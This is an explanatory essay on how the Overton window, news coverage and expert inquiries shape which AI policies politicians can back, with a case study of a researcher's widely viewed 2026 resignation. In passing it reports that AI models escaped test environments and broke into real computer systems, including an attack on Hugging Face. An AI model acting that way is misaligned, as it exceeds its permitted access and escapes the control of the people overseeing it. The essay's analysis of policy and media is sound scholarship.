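# How expert reports and media coverage change which AI policies are politically acceptable

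## What an agenda and an Overton window are

The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming too extreme. The idea comes from a think tank in Michigan, and political writers now use the term for almost any change in what people are willing to say. Agenda-setting, a term from political science and media studies, is the process by which some issues, and not others, get the attention of the media, the public or government. The two are distinct, because an issue can fill the news for a year without changing which policies legislators dare to propose.

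Proposals for governing artificial intelligence range from voluntary promises by companies, through compulsory testing and licensing, to a ban on building some systems. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Legislators run little political risk by talking about frontier AI as an industry. Whether they can now safely talk about extinction is a question about the Overton window.

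### Overton's yardstick

Joseph Overton was an engineer who became senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. In the mid-1990s he needed to explain to donors what their money paid for. His colleague Joseph Lehman later told the radio programme On the Media, in *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, that people give to lawmakers they like, but a think tank has no vote in the legislature. Overton made his case with a picture he called the window of political possibility. According to The New Republic, he never wrote the idea down. After he died in 2003, his colleagues named it the Overton window, and what is known of his thinking comes mostly from them.

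Russell (2006), the Center's earliest article on the subject for general readers, describes a yardstick standing on end. Each mark is a possible policy on one issue, such as schooling, ranging from government running everything to government running nothing. Only one stretch of the yardstick, the window, is politically possible at any time. A politician who stays within it can hope to win re-election or leave the party strong for a successor, but one who strays far outside it can expect to damage those chances. Lehman (2009) explains that Overton stood the yardstick upright, with more freedom at the top, so that people would not read it as left and right. A policy's position on the yardstick does not indicate its merit, and the best option may lie well outside the window.

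Overton's usual example was school choice in Michigan. In the 1980s, politicians there could suggest small changes for home schooling, but no serious politician could contemplate charter schools. By 2006, according to Russell, a candidate could campaign for both and survive politically. The bottom edge of the window had also risen, so proposing new restrictions on home schooling had become unwise. When the window slides, policies at one end become unacceptable as policies at the other become acceptable.

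The yardstick assumes that policy options can be ordered on a single scale, as tax rates can. AI policies fit such a scale only in part. For example, a national law that forbids states to regulate AI means more action by the national government but less regulation overall, so it has no obvious place on the scale.

### Who moves the window

Lehman, who became the Center's president, holds that lawmakers generally do not move the window. The Week's *The Overton window explained* quotes him as saying that politicians are "in the business of detecting where the window is" and then adjusting to it. On this view, political change follows social change, and a legislature mostly ratifies what the public has already decided. But in 2009 he allowed that a few true leaders have the rare ability to shift the window by themselves, and he conceded to On the Media that a transformational figure might do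 it.

The claim is somewhat suspect because Lehman offers no test of it and it suits an organisation that had to persuade donors that research and argument matter long before a vote. It is still useful because it shows that a politician's speech can have two explanations, which the speech alone is not enough to decide between. Suppose a senator says publicly that AI might cause human extinction. If Lehman is right, the senator has probably noticed that saying so is now safe, and the speech is evidence of a change that has already happened. If he is wrong, the speech may be part of what causes the change.

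People on television usually describe the window as a tactic of demanding something outrageous so that a merely bold demand looks moderate. The presenter Rachel Maddow has described it this way, and the activist Sean McElwee told On the Media that he was doing much the same with the call to abolish ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, though he added that the tactic does not work without an organised movement. Lehman says the window is not a negotiating technique, and Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls the popular version a mutant strain of the original. But The New Republic attributes a similar idea to Overton himself, saying he thought that arguing for an unthinkable idea does more than asking for small steps. Without a text by Overton, it is hard to say who is right. Whether extreme demands make moderate ones acceptable is an empirical question, and the definition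 of the window does not depend on the answer.

### Treviño's six steps, and what they run together

Joshua Treviño, a conservative writer who worked at a free-market think tank, gave the Overton window its best-known scale in a 2006 blog post. An idea passes through roughly six steps: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy. The window includes every step from "acceptable" onward. A writer at the liberal blog Daily Kos, who disliked Treviño's politics but admired the method, reprinted much of the post along with an email from Treviño. In the email, Treviño cautioned that the method creates political possibilities but does not by itself win elections or pass laws.

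As vocabulary the scale is handy. As an account of how laws come about it is poor, because it puts in single file several things that vary separately:

- Salience is how much attention an issue gets and how important people say it is.
- Acceptability is whether a politician can back a policy in public without serious cost.
- Public support is the share of people who favour the policy when someone asks them.
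- Adoption is the policy's becoming law, regulation or binding government practice.

Salience is a property of an issue, while the other three are properties of a particular policy. So evidence that AI is rising up the agenda is not evidence that licensing AI developers has become acceptable, or vice versa.

In 2006 Treviño classed school vouchers, public money that parents can spend on private schooling, as acceptable in Michigan, where voters had recently rejected them soundly. Vouchers had attention, and politicians could back them without ruining their careers, but most voters opposed them and they did not become law. A policy can also become law without popular support. In 2023 Michigan's legislature repealed a law that had protected workers from having to support a union, although Lehman claims on a Mackinac Center page that polls still showed people disliked compelling workers to do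 so. He had campaigned for the repealed law, so his reading of the polls needs some caution.

### Three agendas and Kingdon's window

The word "agenda" covers three lists. The media agenda consists of the issues that news organisations cover most, the public agenda of those that people name as important, and the government agenda of those that officials give serious attention. An issue can stay on one list for years without reaching another, and the same issue can mean different things on each. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes a study by Schiff (2024) of AI and the US Congress. Public attention to AI on social media led policymakers' attention only where the public was discussing AI's economic side. Public discussion of ethics had no such effect, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics. Measured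 attention to AI can therefore rise in both groups while they focus on different aspects of it.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines how issues reach the government agenda in the United States. It describes three streams that run largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with, perhaps because of an accident or a failing programme. In the policy stream, analysts and other specialists develop proposals, and the ones that last tend to be detailed and technically workable. The politics stream includes elections, changes of personnel, interest group campaigns and shifts in the public mood.

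The streams occasionally meet in what Kingdon calls a policy window, a short period in which people recognise a problem, a proposal is ready and politicians have a motive to act. Usually somebody has to join the streams, and Kingdon calls such people policy entrepreneurs. They may be lobbyists working openly or little-known academics. An expert who warns of a danger but proposes no law has a narrower role, for which Knaggård (2015) coined the term problem broker.

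Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts suddenly to another problem before anyone can work out the options from scratch, so a proposal may have to exist before the attention arrives. Most windows close unused, and a disaster does not guarantee that one will open. Birkland (1998), in Signé's summary, found that the effect of a focusing event (a sudden, visible harm or near miss that draws attention to a problem) depends on the field in which it occurs, for instance on how clear the causes are and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

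Kingdon and Overton use "window" to mean different things. Overton's window is a range of acceptable options, which exists even for issues that nobody is discussing. Kingdon's policy window is a period when action is possible, and it is closed most of the time. A proposal can stay inside Overton's window for a decade without advancing because nobody is attending to the problem. A policy window can also open when the only available proposal is one that politicians dare not support, in which case they will probably not act. Sometimes one event changes both windows. In *The Overton Window*, an opinion piece for The Daily Wire, Lehman gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew attention to a danger and within weeks made forced closures and travel bans acceptable to a public that would not have tolerated them before.

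Kingdon's framework explains agendas, but a proposal on the agenda is still some way from adoption. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* describes an extension of the framework that adds a later stage, in which political leaders must find a majority and win over or bypass the actors who can block a measure. A veto point is a place in the lawmaking process where one actor or a minority can stop a bill. A bill can fail at a veto point even when most members are willing to vote for it, so its failure is weak evidence that the policy was unacceptable.

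### How to tell what is acceptable

Nobody can observe political acceptability directly, because it depends on what would happen to a politician who took a certain position, and most politicians don't want to risk testing that. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, and each of the usual kinds is incomplete.

| Indicator | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | A committee gave the issue some of its time | Whether any member would back a given policy; a chair may call a hearing in order to attack an idea |
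| Bills introduced | At least one legislator will put a name to the idea | Whether colleagues would follow, and whether the sponsor expects the bill to go anywhere |
| Public statements by legislators | Which members will take the position openly, and in what words | Members who agree and keep quiet; a speaker in a safe seat, or about to retire, runs less risk than others |
| Party platforms | A position that the party will put before voters | Changes between elections, dissent inside the party, and how much the leaders care |
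| Polls | The share of respondents who favour a policy as the question words it | How strongly they feel, and whether it would change their vote |

Bill counts probably mislead most often, because they look like progress toward a law. A bill by one legislator shows that an idea can be voiced, but not that it is broadly acceptable. If every colleague declines to co-sponsor the bill, that may suggest the idea is not broadly acceptable. Co-sponsors from both parties are stronger evidence of acceptability, particularly if some of them hold competitive seats. Opponents also provide evidence when they argue over a bill's details rather than ridicule it, because they are then treating it as a real possibility.

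National polls can also mislead because they combine the parties. A policy with 60 per cent support overall can still ruin a politician whose own primary voters detest it, so acceptability is better measured party by party. During the 2016 presidential campaign, The New Republic went further, arguing that the Republican and Democratic bases each had their own window and that there was no longer a national one. That seems too strong for issues on which the parties have yet to take sides.

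### Shifts that people notice afterwards

The main weakness of the concept is that people tend to apply it after the fact. In its own explanation of the window, the Mackinac Center takes the passage of Prohibition as evidence that banning alcohol was then inside the window, and the lack of any politician who now wants a ban as evidence that the window has since moved. In a more recent article, the Mackinac Center (2025) describes how Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, pressed for tougher laws for decades and got them, and attributes this to a shift in the Overton window. The window may have shifted, but if the only evidence that a policy became acceptable is that legislators adopted it, then its acceptability cannot also explain why they adopted it.

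Lehman grants that locating the edges of the window is "a judgment call" and thinks elected officials are unusually good at it. Outsiders are evidently worse at it. When Donald Trump won the Republican nomination in 2016, commentators said he had moved the window rightward by floating extreme policies. The New Republic replied that he had played to a bloc of voters who already wanted those policies. Both explanations fit the outcome, and it would take an earlier measurement of the window to tell whether it had moved or was already wider than the commentators believed.

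Scholars who use Kingdon's framework have had similar trouble. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg cite reviews that found 645 articles applying it between 2000 and 2022, and say the vast majority of such work is case studies. They warn against story-telling and confirmation bias, and recommend explicit hypotheses and consistent measures of figurative terms like "window".

Changes in the Overton window can likewise be measured with a before-and-after comparison that the researcher fixes in advance. To test the claim that an expert report made the licensing of frontier AI acceptable, a researcher would write down the exact policy, choose a legislature, and count the members of each party who publicly backed that policy in the year before the report and in the year after. It would help to track a second AI policy that the report did not discuss, since a general rise in attention to AI would probably increase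 support for both. The comparison would not prove that the report caused the change, because something else may have happened in the same month. Without the earlier count, though, finding many legislators in favour of licensing after the report would be equally good evidence that licensing was already acceptable and nobody had asked them about it.

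## How news coverage makes an issue a priority

In the usual account of how an issue becomes a priority, something happens, journalists cover it, readers come to think the issue is important, and politicians turn to whatever their voters think is important. Researchers have tested the links between these steps separately for half a century, and each link sometimes fails. Politicians also read the news themselves, so they may react to a story before most voters have heard of it.

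### From event to coverage

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw estimated that newspaper editors used only about 15 per cent of the material available to them on a given day. The stories that editors do run may focus on the contest between politicians rather than political issues, as did much of the news McCombs and Shaw collected on the 1968 US presidential campaign. Analysis of the race, such as whether the candidate could win, made up 25 per cent of the major coverage of Richard Nixon and 35 per cent of that of George Wallace.

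Something similar may have happened to early warnings about AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher there, both resigned in May 2024. Six months earlier, the company's directors had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that this affected how people saw the resignations, and that much of the public took them as an internal corporate story with no bearing on society.

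Outlets also watch one another. *The contingency of intermedia agenda setting* (2008) tracked daily attention to 25 issues in nine Belgian media over eight years and found that outlets influence each other mainly in the short term. If that holds elsewhere, a story that no rival picks up within days probably won't spread. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that found coverage of generative AI spikes around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. A danger that builds up slowly has no such event to prompt coverage. The paper also cites Canadian researchers who found that their country's mainstream media were reluctant to cover controversies about AI, which they attribute to a shared wish to promote Canada's AI industry.

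### From coverage to public concern

McCombs and Shaw wanted to know whether voters' priorities match those of the news. In September and October 1968, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They chose them at random from the voter lists of five precincts and kept only people who had not firmly decided how to vote. Each voter named what they saw as the main issues, regardless of what the candidates were talking about. The researchers also sorted by topic the political content of the nine sources that supplied almost all of the town's political news: four North Carolina newspapers, the New York Times, Time, Newsweek and the evening news on CBS and NBC.

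The two sets of priorities were nearly the same. The correlation between the news media's emphasis and the voters' emphasis was 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were listening only to their preferred candidate. Among the 45 voters who leaned towards one, priorities matched all the political news better than the news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons. The result fits the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about" even if it seldom tells them what to think.

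The near-perfect correlations are less impressive than they look, because the paper's tables list only five main issues and a high correlation is easy to get with so few. McCombs and Shaw wrote that correlations do not prove agenda-setting. They thought it unlikely that voters' concerns had shaped the coverage, because five of the nine sources were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill. But a third factor could have shaped both. The candidates were campaigning on these issues, and a war in which local men were fighting could have ranked first in both the news and voters' concerns without the coverage having made it a priority for voters.

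Ruling out such explanations requires choosing at random what the news covers, which editors do not normally allow. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent almost five years persuading 48 mostly small outlets to cooperate, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. In each run, the researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration or climate. Two to five outlets then agreed on a subject within it, and each prepared an article. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for the articles to appear in, leaving the other for comparison. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

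An average run added about three articles to the national supply. Twitter posts in the whole policy area rose by 19.4 per cent on the first day, and the effect was gone by about the sixth. The week's total was 13,166 additional posts. The paper's headline figure, an increase of 62.7 per cent, compares that total with an average day's posts; compared with a full week's posts, the increase was 10.4 per cent. The number of people posting rose by 23.9 per cent on the first day, so the extra posts did not come only from regular posters. Republicans and Democrats reacted about equally, as did men and women.

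This experiment is the best evidence that coverage causes public discussion, and the effect is large for just three articles in small publications. Major outlets may have a much bigger effect. When the New York Times ran a story on fracking and drinking water at a quiet moment, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 per cent for a day, though King and colleagues had no control over that story and treat the figure as informal. The experiment left out breaking news and favoured quiet weeks, so it provides little evidence about how one story fares against several others. It also measured how much people posted about an issue, not whether they thought it one of the country's most important problems, which is what McCombs and Shaw had asked about.

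The evidence on that kind of concern is more mixed. A Swedish study that Bruinsma and colleagues describe found that people came to see heavily covered issues as more important over time, but it found no such effect for issues that got little coverage. Some scholars have argued since 2008 that the link is weakening in the United States, because people now choose outlets that suit their existing interests and no longer share one national agenda. Republicans and Democrats reacted equally in the Twitter experiment, which counts somewhat against this argument, at least for people who post about politics.

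### From concern to politicians' attention

For years, studies disagreed about whether news coverage influences politicians. *One concept, many interpretations* cites three studies from 1987 to 1998 that found strong media influence on politics, and two, from 1977 and 1994, that found none. In 2006, Walgrave and Van Aelst proposed in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* that both sets of findings could be right because the researchers had designed their studies differently. They hypothesized that the influence of the news depends on which media and which part of politics a researcher measures, the type of issue, and the country and period.

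The effect a study finds of news coverage on politics probably depends a great deal on which political activity it measures. A member of parliament can ask a question about this morning's front page by the afternoon with little effort, while a law needs a majority, drafting time and usually a ministry's help. Two researchers could therefore study the same newspapers in the same year and report opposite results because one counted questions and the other counted laws. The type of issue may also matter. Politicians hear about rents and hospital queues directly from people who visit their offices, but few voters have first-hand experience of an AI system escaping its test environment, so politicians depend more on journalists and experts for that subject.

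Walgrave and Van Aelst called their theory preliminary, and they had few earlier studies to draw on. *Introduction. Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* counts eighteen empirical studies of the question up to the mid-2000s and more than thirty in the decade from 2005. The theory is more useful as a warning against general claims than for predicting whether a particular story will reach the legislature. Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, adds that politicians can have a reason to react even when the public is not worried, because the news lets politicians, interest groups and the public respond to one another on a small number of core issues. A minister may therefore respond to a story mainly because the opposition has also read it.

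Influence can also run from politicians to the public. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research which found that Swedish voters in the 1980s and 1990s adopted party representatives' opinions on computers and robotics, and not the reverse. They also cite research on Britain, which found that national media tend to lead the conversation but that politicians and journalists influence each other.

### What the news has stressed about AI

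Bruinsma and colleagues collected opinion pieces published in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, they kept the 74 that were really about it. Three readers judged whether the core argument of each piece concerned a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk at all. The study supports the claim that academics, not politicians, led Sweden's debate about AI, but the researchers did not analyse parliamentary debates or test whether newspaper articles came before or after political attention.

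The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and those about short-term risks increased the most. Of the 74 pieces published over the whole period, 31 dealt with short-term risk, 11 with long-term risk and 32 with neither. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, and politicians wrote 12 or 14 (the paper gives both counts). No piece by a politician or computer scientist made long-term risk its main argument. The long-term warnings came largely from a few people in mathematics, philosophy and economics, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

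"Led" here means that academics wrote the most, particularly about risk. Politicians' silence on existential risk would fit the idea that the subject was outside the Overton window in Sweden before late 2023. But they may have had no interest in it, or have raised it somewhere other than the opinion pages, and a count of who publishes cannot show which explanation is right.

A larger study, of news reports rather than opinion pieces, found a similar order of priorities. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract the harms attributed to AI in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the six groups of harms, societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and effects on thinking. Existential risks came fifth,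 ahead only of environmental ones.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at six countries, classifying 12,385 articles that reported some harm from AI. Its data overlap with those in the same three authors' other paper, so the two papers do not confirm each other independently. The table gives the percentage of articles that mention each of the four kinds of risk that can be compared across countries and across the political leanings of the press. An article can mention several.

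| Kind of risk | US, all outlets | UK | Australia | US, left-leaning | US, right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 20.8 |

The national differences are modest, but those between left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets are large. The percentages understate them because outlets can cover different problems under the same category. Discrimination appears more often in right-leaning outlets, where it frequently means bias against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets write about facial recognition that leads to the arrest of an innocent Black woman, or mortgage software that turns down applicants of colour. About 20 per cent of the American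 articles mentioned failures or limits of AI systems. Among these, left-leaning outlets wrote about weak safeguards in chatbots and right-leaning ones about extinction and loss of control. Readers on both sides could therefore tell a pollster that AI risk worries them but have quite different laws in mind.

Both papers have gaps that matter for judging what is on the agenda. For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had found, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so free outlets are overrepresented. The data also stop in October 2024, so they cannot show how the press has covered extinction since then, and 2026 brought much more news on the subject.

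### Three resignations

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked there for four months, and before that at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Researchers had quit over safety before, with much less effect. According to Lichtenberg, Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, reached about 1 million.

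Three sources support the figures for Coxon. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* gives more than 115 million views, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* gives more than 125 million. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gives 169 million by 13 September, which is consistent with a count that was still rising. Paddo also says this is 28 times Leike's total, which implies about 6 million for Leike, although both writers may have taken that number from the same source. Sharma's figure comes only from Lichtenberg and covers only the first 48 hours. Even if Sharma's post eventually drew five times that many views, Coxon's would still have had at least twenty times as many as Sharma's.

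X counts a view each time a post is displayed, so one person can account for several views, and Lichtenberg is wrong to write of over 100 million accounts. The gap is still too large for such corrections to eliminate. There are four proposed explanations, and we can at least partly test a prediction of each against the three cases.

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is that Coxon posted to an audience that had already turned against the industry. In polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, opinion on data centres went from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent disagreed that building them rapidly is a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. At least 71 per cent opposed having one nearby in polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov. All these figures come from a single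 article, and Fortune discloses that journalists used generative AI as a research tool for it, so the figures deserve some caution.

Sharma's resignation spread less widely than Leike's, even though Leike posted when data centres were hardly a public issue. This counts against the idea that hostility to data centres drove the reach of resignations, although the difference could also be because opinion was only just turning in February or because Leike was better known. But the polls are American while X is worldwide, and people who fear for their electricity bills have no obvious reason to share a post about extinction. Hostility to data centres may better explain why politicians were ready to respond than why the post spread.

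**Recent incidents** are an explanation that better fits the timing. Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or into real computer systems. In the thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reproduces in Croatian, Coxon described the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a warning that had made agreement between American companies more feasible. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems that same week, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

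Incidents alone were apparently not enough, however. In July, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. According to Lichtenberg, the letter drew no response comparable to the resignation's, even though it followed a recent incident and had far more people behind it. Perhaps incidents needed to accumulate first. A letter is also less interesting to read than one person's account of why he left.

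**Endorsement by colleagues.** Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team working on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his reply the next morning. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, a figure that Free Press Journal says assumed neither stronger regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within days the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

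Such support makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled employee, and it gave journalists a second story. Hubinger replied early enough to have helped the post spread. Amodei's statement was more likely a result of the post's success, because a chief executive has little reason to answer a post that few people have seen. Leike's case also slightly weakens the idea that endorsements made the post spread. Sutskever, who was more famous than Leike, left OpenAI in the same month amid disputes over safety. His departure was a kind of endorsement, but Leike's post still did not pass 6 million views. Comparing hourly view counts with the times of the main replies would help show how much endorsement mattered.

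Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, use the term **availability cascade** for a process in which repeating a belief makes it seem more credible, which leads more people to repeat it. Lichtenberg stresses that the belief can be true or false. He links this process to an information cascade, in which people see that many others have made up their minds and copy them instead of using their own judgement. Small accidents can start either process, such as which accounts happen to share a post in its first hour.

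A cascade explains the size of the gap well, because a process that feeds on itself can turn a small early advantage into an enormous one. Its weakness is that it would have fitted just as well if Sharma's post had spread widely and Coxon's had not. It also combines easily with the other three explanations, since an anxious audience or a prominent endorsement makes a cascade easier to start. Its main value is as a reason not to infer from 100 million views that Coxon's warning is better founded than Leike's was.

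Leike's post differed in substance from Coxon's, although Lichtenberg calls it "nearly identical" and all four explanations depend on the posts being roughly interchangeable. In the passage Lichtenberg quotes, Leike criticized how a company was run, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company. His blunter message and greater credibility could explain part of the difference. The three resignations differ in at least five ways, so nobody can determine how much each factor contributed. Recent incidents and the bluntness of the message seem most likely to have started the effect, with endorsement and copying making it much bigger.

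### Attention without a policy

Lichtenberg cites the size of the post's audience, and the responses from senators of both parties within about two days, as evidence that the Overton window is open. The senators' words are evidence that a politician can now talk about extinction. The view count is evidence only of salience. It includes people who shared the post to mock it, and it doesn't show whether readers wanted a pause, a licensing scheme, a treaty or nothing.

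Experiments give some reason to expect that news coverage can draw attention to an issue without changing people's opinions on policy. Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, and reported them in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*. They showed consenting visitors a copy of the site's front page with either a true story or a false version of it, and explained the deception afterwards. The experiments covered crime, the economy, the environment and equality between men and women, and each had between 3,251 and 4,296 participants. Crime was in fact falling, and 68.5 per cent of those who read that it was falling then answered correctly, against 35.2 per cent of those who read that it was rising. On all four subjects, the stories had close to zero effect on political attitudes and policy preferences.

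The null result is limited in scope because participants saw one story once and answered questions straight away, and some of the policies were only loosely connected to the news. For example, participants who read that crime was falling were asked about facial recognition in public places, and the news may have given them no reason to change their minds about it. Months of coverage might have more effect. In the earlier Twitter experiment, the balance of opinion in public posts moved by 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the published articles, though King and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind or whether people who already agreed had begun to speak up.

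A change in who speaks up may matter to a politician even if no opinions have changed, because it alters the response she expects when she takes a position. But she would need to know what people are speaking up for. The reaction against data centres is more informative than the reaction to Coxon because it concerns a definite policy. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed the industry to their states, but in the summer of 2026 both moved to pause or restrict new building. That is fairly good evidence that restricting data centres had become acceptable in both parties. The evidence does not extend to licensing AI developers or halting the training of new models. Neither governor was proposing those policies by restricting data centres, and they would do little to lower electricity bills in the short run.

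## How an expert inquiry makes a policy respectable

Coxon's post drew enormous attention, but politicians still had to work out which law, if any, to support. Governments often hand that work to an expert inquiry, a body that a government or parliament appoints to take evidence and publish findings or recommendations. Its members may be experts, or legislators advised by experts. Most inquiries can only advise, but they can still change which policies a politician dares to back, and some of that change may come long before anyone reads the report.

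### From appointment to follow-up

In the United States, the president can create a commission by directive, or Congress and the president can create one by law. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, counts more than 170 commissions that Congress has established since 1989. In the United Kingdom, ministers set up public inquiries, and in April 2026 the Institute for Government, a think tank in London, counted 25 that were ongoing or announced. As soon as a commission or inquiry is appointed, legislators who would otherwise have to endorse or reject a controversial idea can answer that it is being looked into. That suits those who want to avoid the subject, but it also lets legislators treat the idea as an open question even if their party used to dismiss it.

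The terms of reference then set what the inquiry may look at, so a government can use them to keep some remedies out of the discussion. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama describes a commission that President George W. Bush created in 2004, within days of hearing that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction. Bush asked the panel, led by the former Democratic senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, to examine the intelligence agencies' failures. Democratic leaders objected that its mandate left out how the White House had handled the intelligence.

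The terms an inquiry uses can also remain in use after it ends. Tama credits the Hart-Rudman Commission, which reported on national security in early 2001, with being among the first to use the phrase "homeland security" in American politics. Erik Dahl notes this in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a discussion of Tama's book. A politician probably takes less risk repeating a term from an official report than one from a campaign group.

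A commission's membership affects who will trust its findings. The 9/11 Commission had five Republicans and five Democrats, all former public officials. In the Good Authority article *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, Tama argues that the best members are people of stature from both parties who do not hold office, because they feel less pressure to follow a party line. A legislator who suspects that computer scientists exaggerate may listen to a former colleague who has spent a year hearing their evidence. Hearings also give members from opposing parties the same facts to argue over, and legislators can copy definitions from the commission's report into a bill.

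Two inquiries into the September 2001 attacks show how much an inquiry's influence depends on its members agreeing. The intelligence committees of the House and Senate investigated first and uncovered important failings, but their members split along party lines and some wrote harsh dissents. The public took little interest in their proposals. The 9/11 Commission reported unanimously and attracted far more support. Tama argues that legislators take a unanimous report from a politically mixed panel as a sign that a proposal is sound and that they can safely support it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* likewise lists as one advantage of a commission that its findings may be "more politically acceptable".

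The recommendations are often old. Glenn Hastedt, another reviewer in the discussion by Holsti and colleagues, traces the idea of a single director of national intelligence to a 1971 report. The idea gained political momentum only when the 9/11 Commission proposed it. In such cases, Tama writes, a commission places "a veneer of bipartisan credibility over existing ideas". He found that journalists and lawmakers rarely discuss more than a handful of a report's proposals. The proposals that commission members put in the executive summary and repeat in interviews therefore have the best chance.

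When a government officially replies to an inquiry, it has to take a position on each recommendation or be seen avoiding one. Bush ordered the heads of agencies to explain how they would carry out each of the Robb-Silberman Commission's 74 proposals, and his homeland security adviser kept pressing those who resisted. Few inquiries are followed up so closely. *How public inquiries can lead to change* (Institute for Government, 2017) found that parliamentary select committees, which scrutinise departments, had fully followed up only six of 68 public inquiries held in the UK since 1990. The UK had spent £639 million on inquiries over about 30 years, according to the Institute's announcement, *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations*. *Exhaustive public inquiries undermined by "patchy" follow-up* (IFSEC Insider) reported that about one inquiry in seven took five years or longer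 to publish its findings. By then, the ministers who appointed it may well have left office.

One of the six was Robert Francis's inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, which ran hospitals in England. The Institute presents it as a model in *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*. The Department of Health published an interim plan within a month and a detailed two-volume plan nine months later, and the health committee held its own investigation.

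Six out of 68 counts parliamentary scrutiny, though, not results. Ministers may have carried out many recommendations that no committee checked. The figure is better evidence that a minister can publicly welcome a report and then do little, with only a small risk that Parliament will call her back to explain. In its *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*, the UK government has since promised to examine how to make its replies to inquiries, and its follow-up on the advice it accepts, more transparent and accountable.

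### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

In 2003 Cash, Clark and colleagues proposed a test for expert advice in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*. They argued that advice is more likely to affect decisions if its audience finds it credible, relevant and legitimate all at once. An earlier working paper by several of the same researchers, Cash, Clark and colleagues' *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), defines the three terms:

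- Credible advice meets the audience's standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.
- Relevant advice bears on a choice that the audience actually faces, and it arrives in time. The researchers call this "salience", though they do not mean public attention.
- Legitimate advice comes from a process that the audience considers fair and that took account of its values and concerns.

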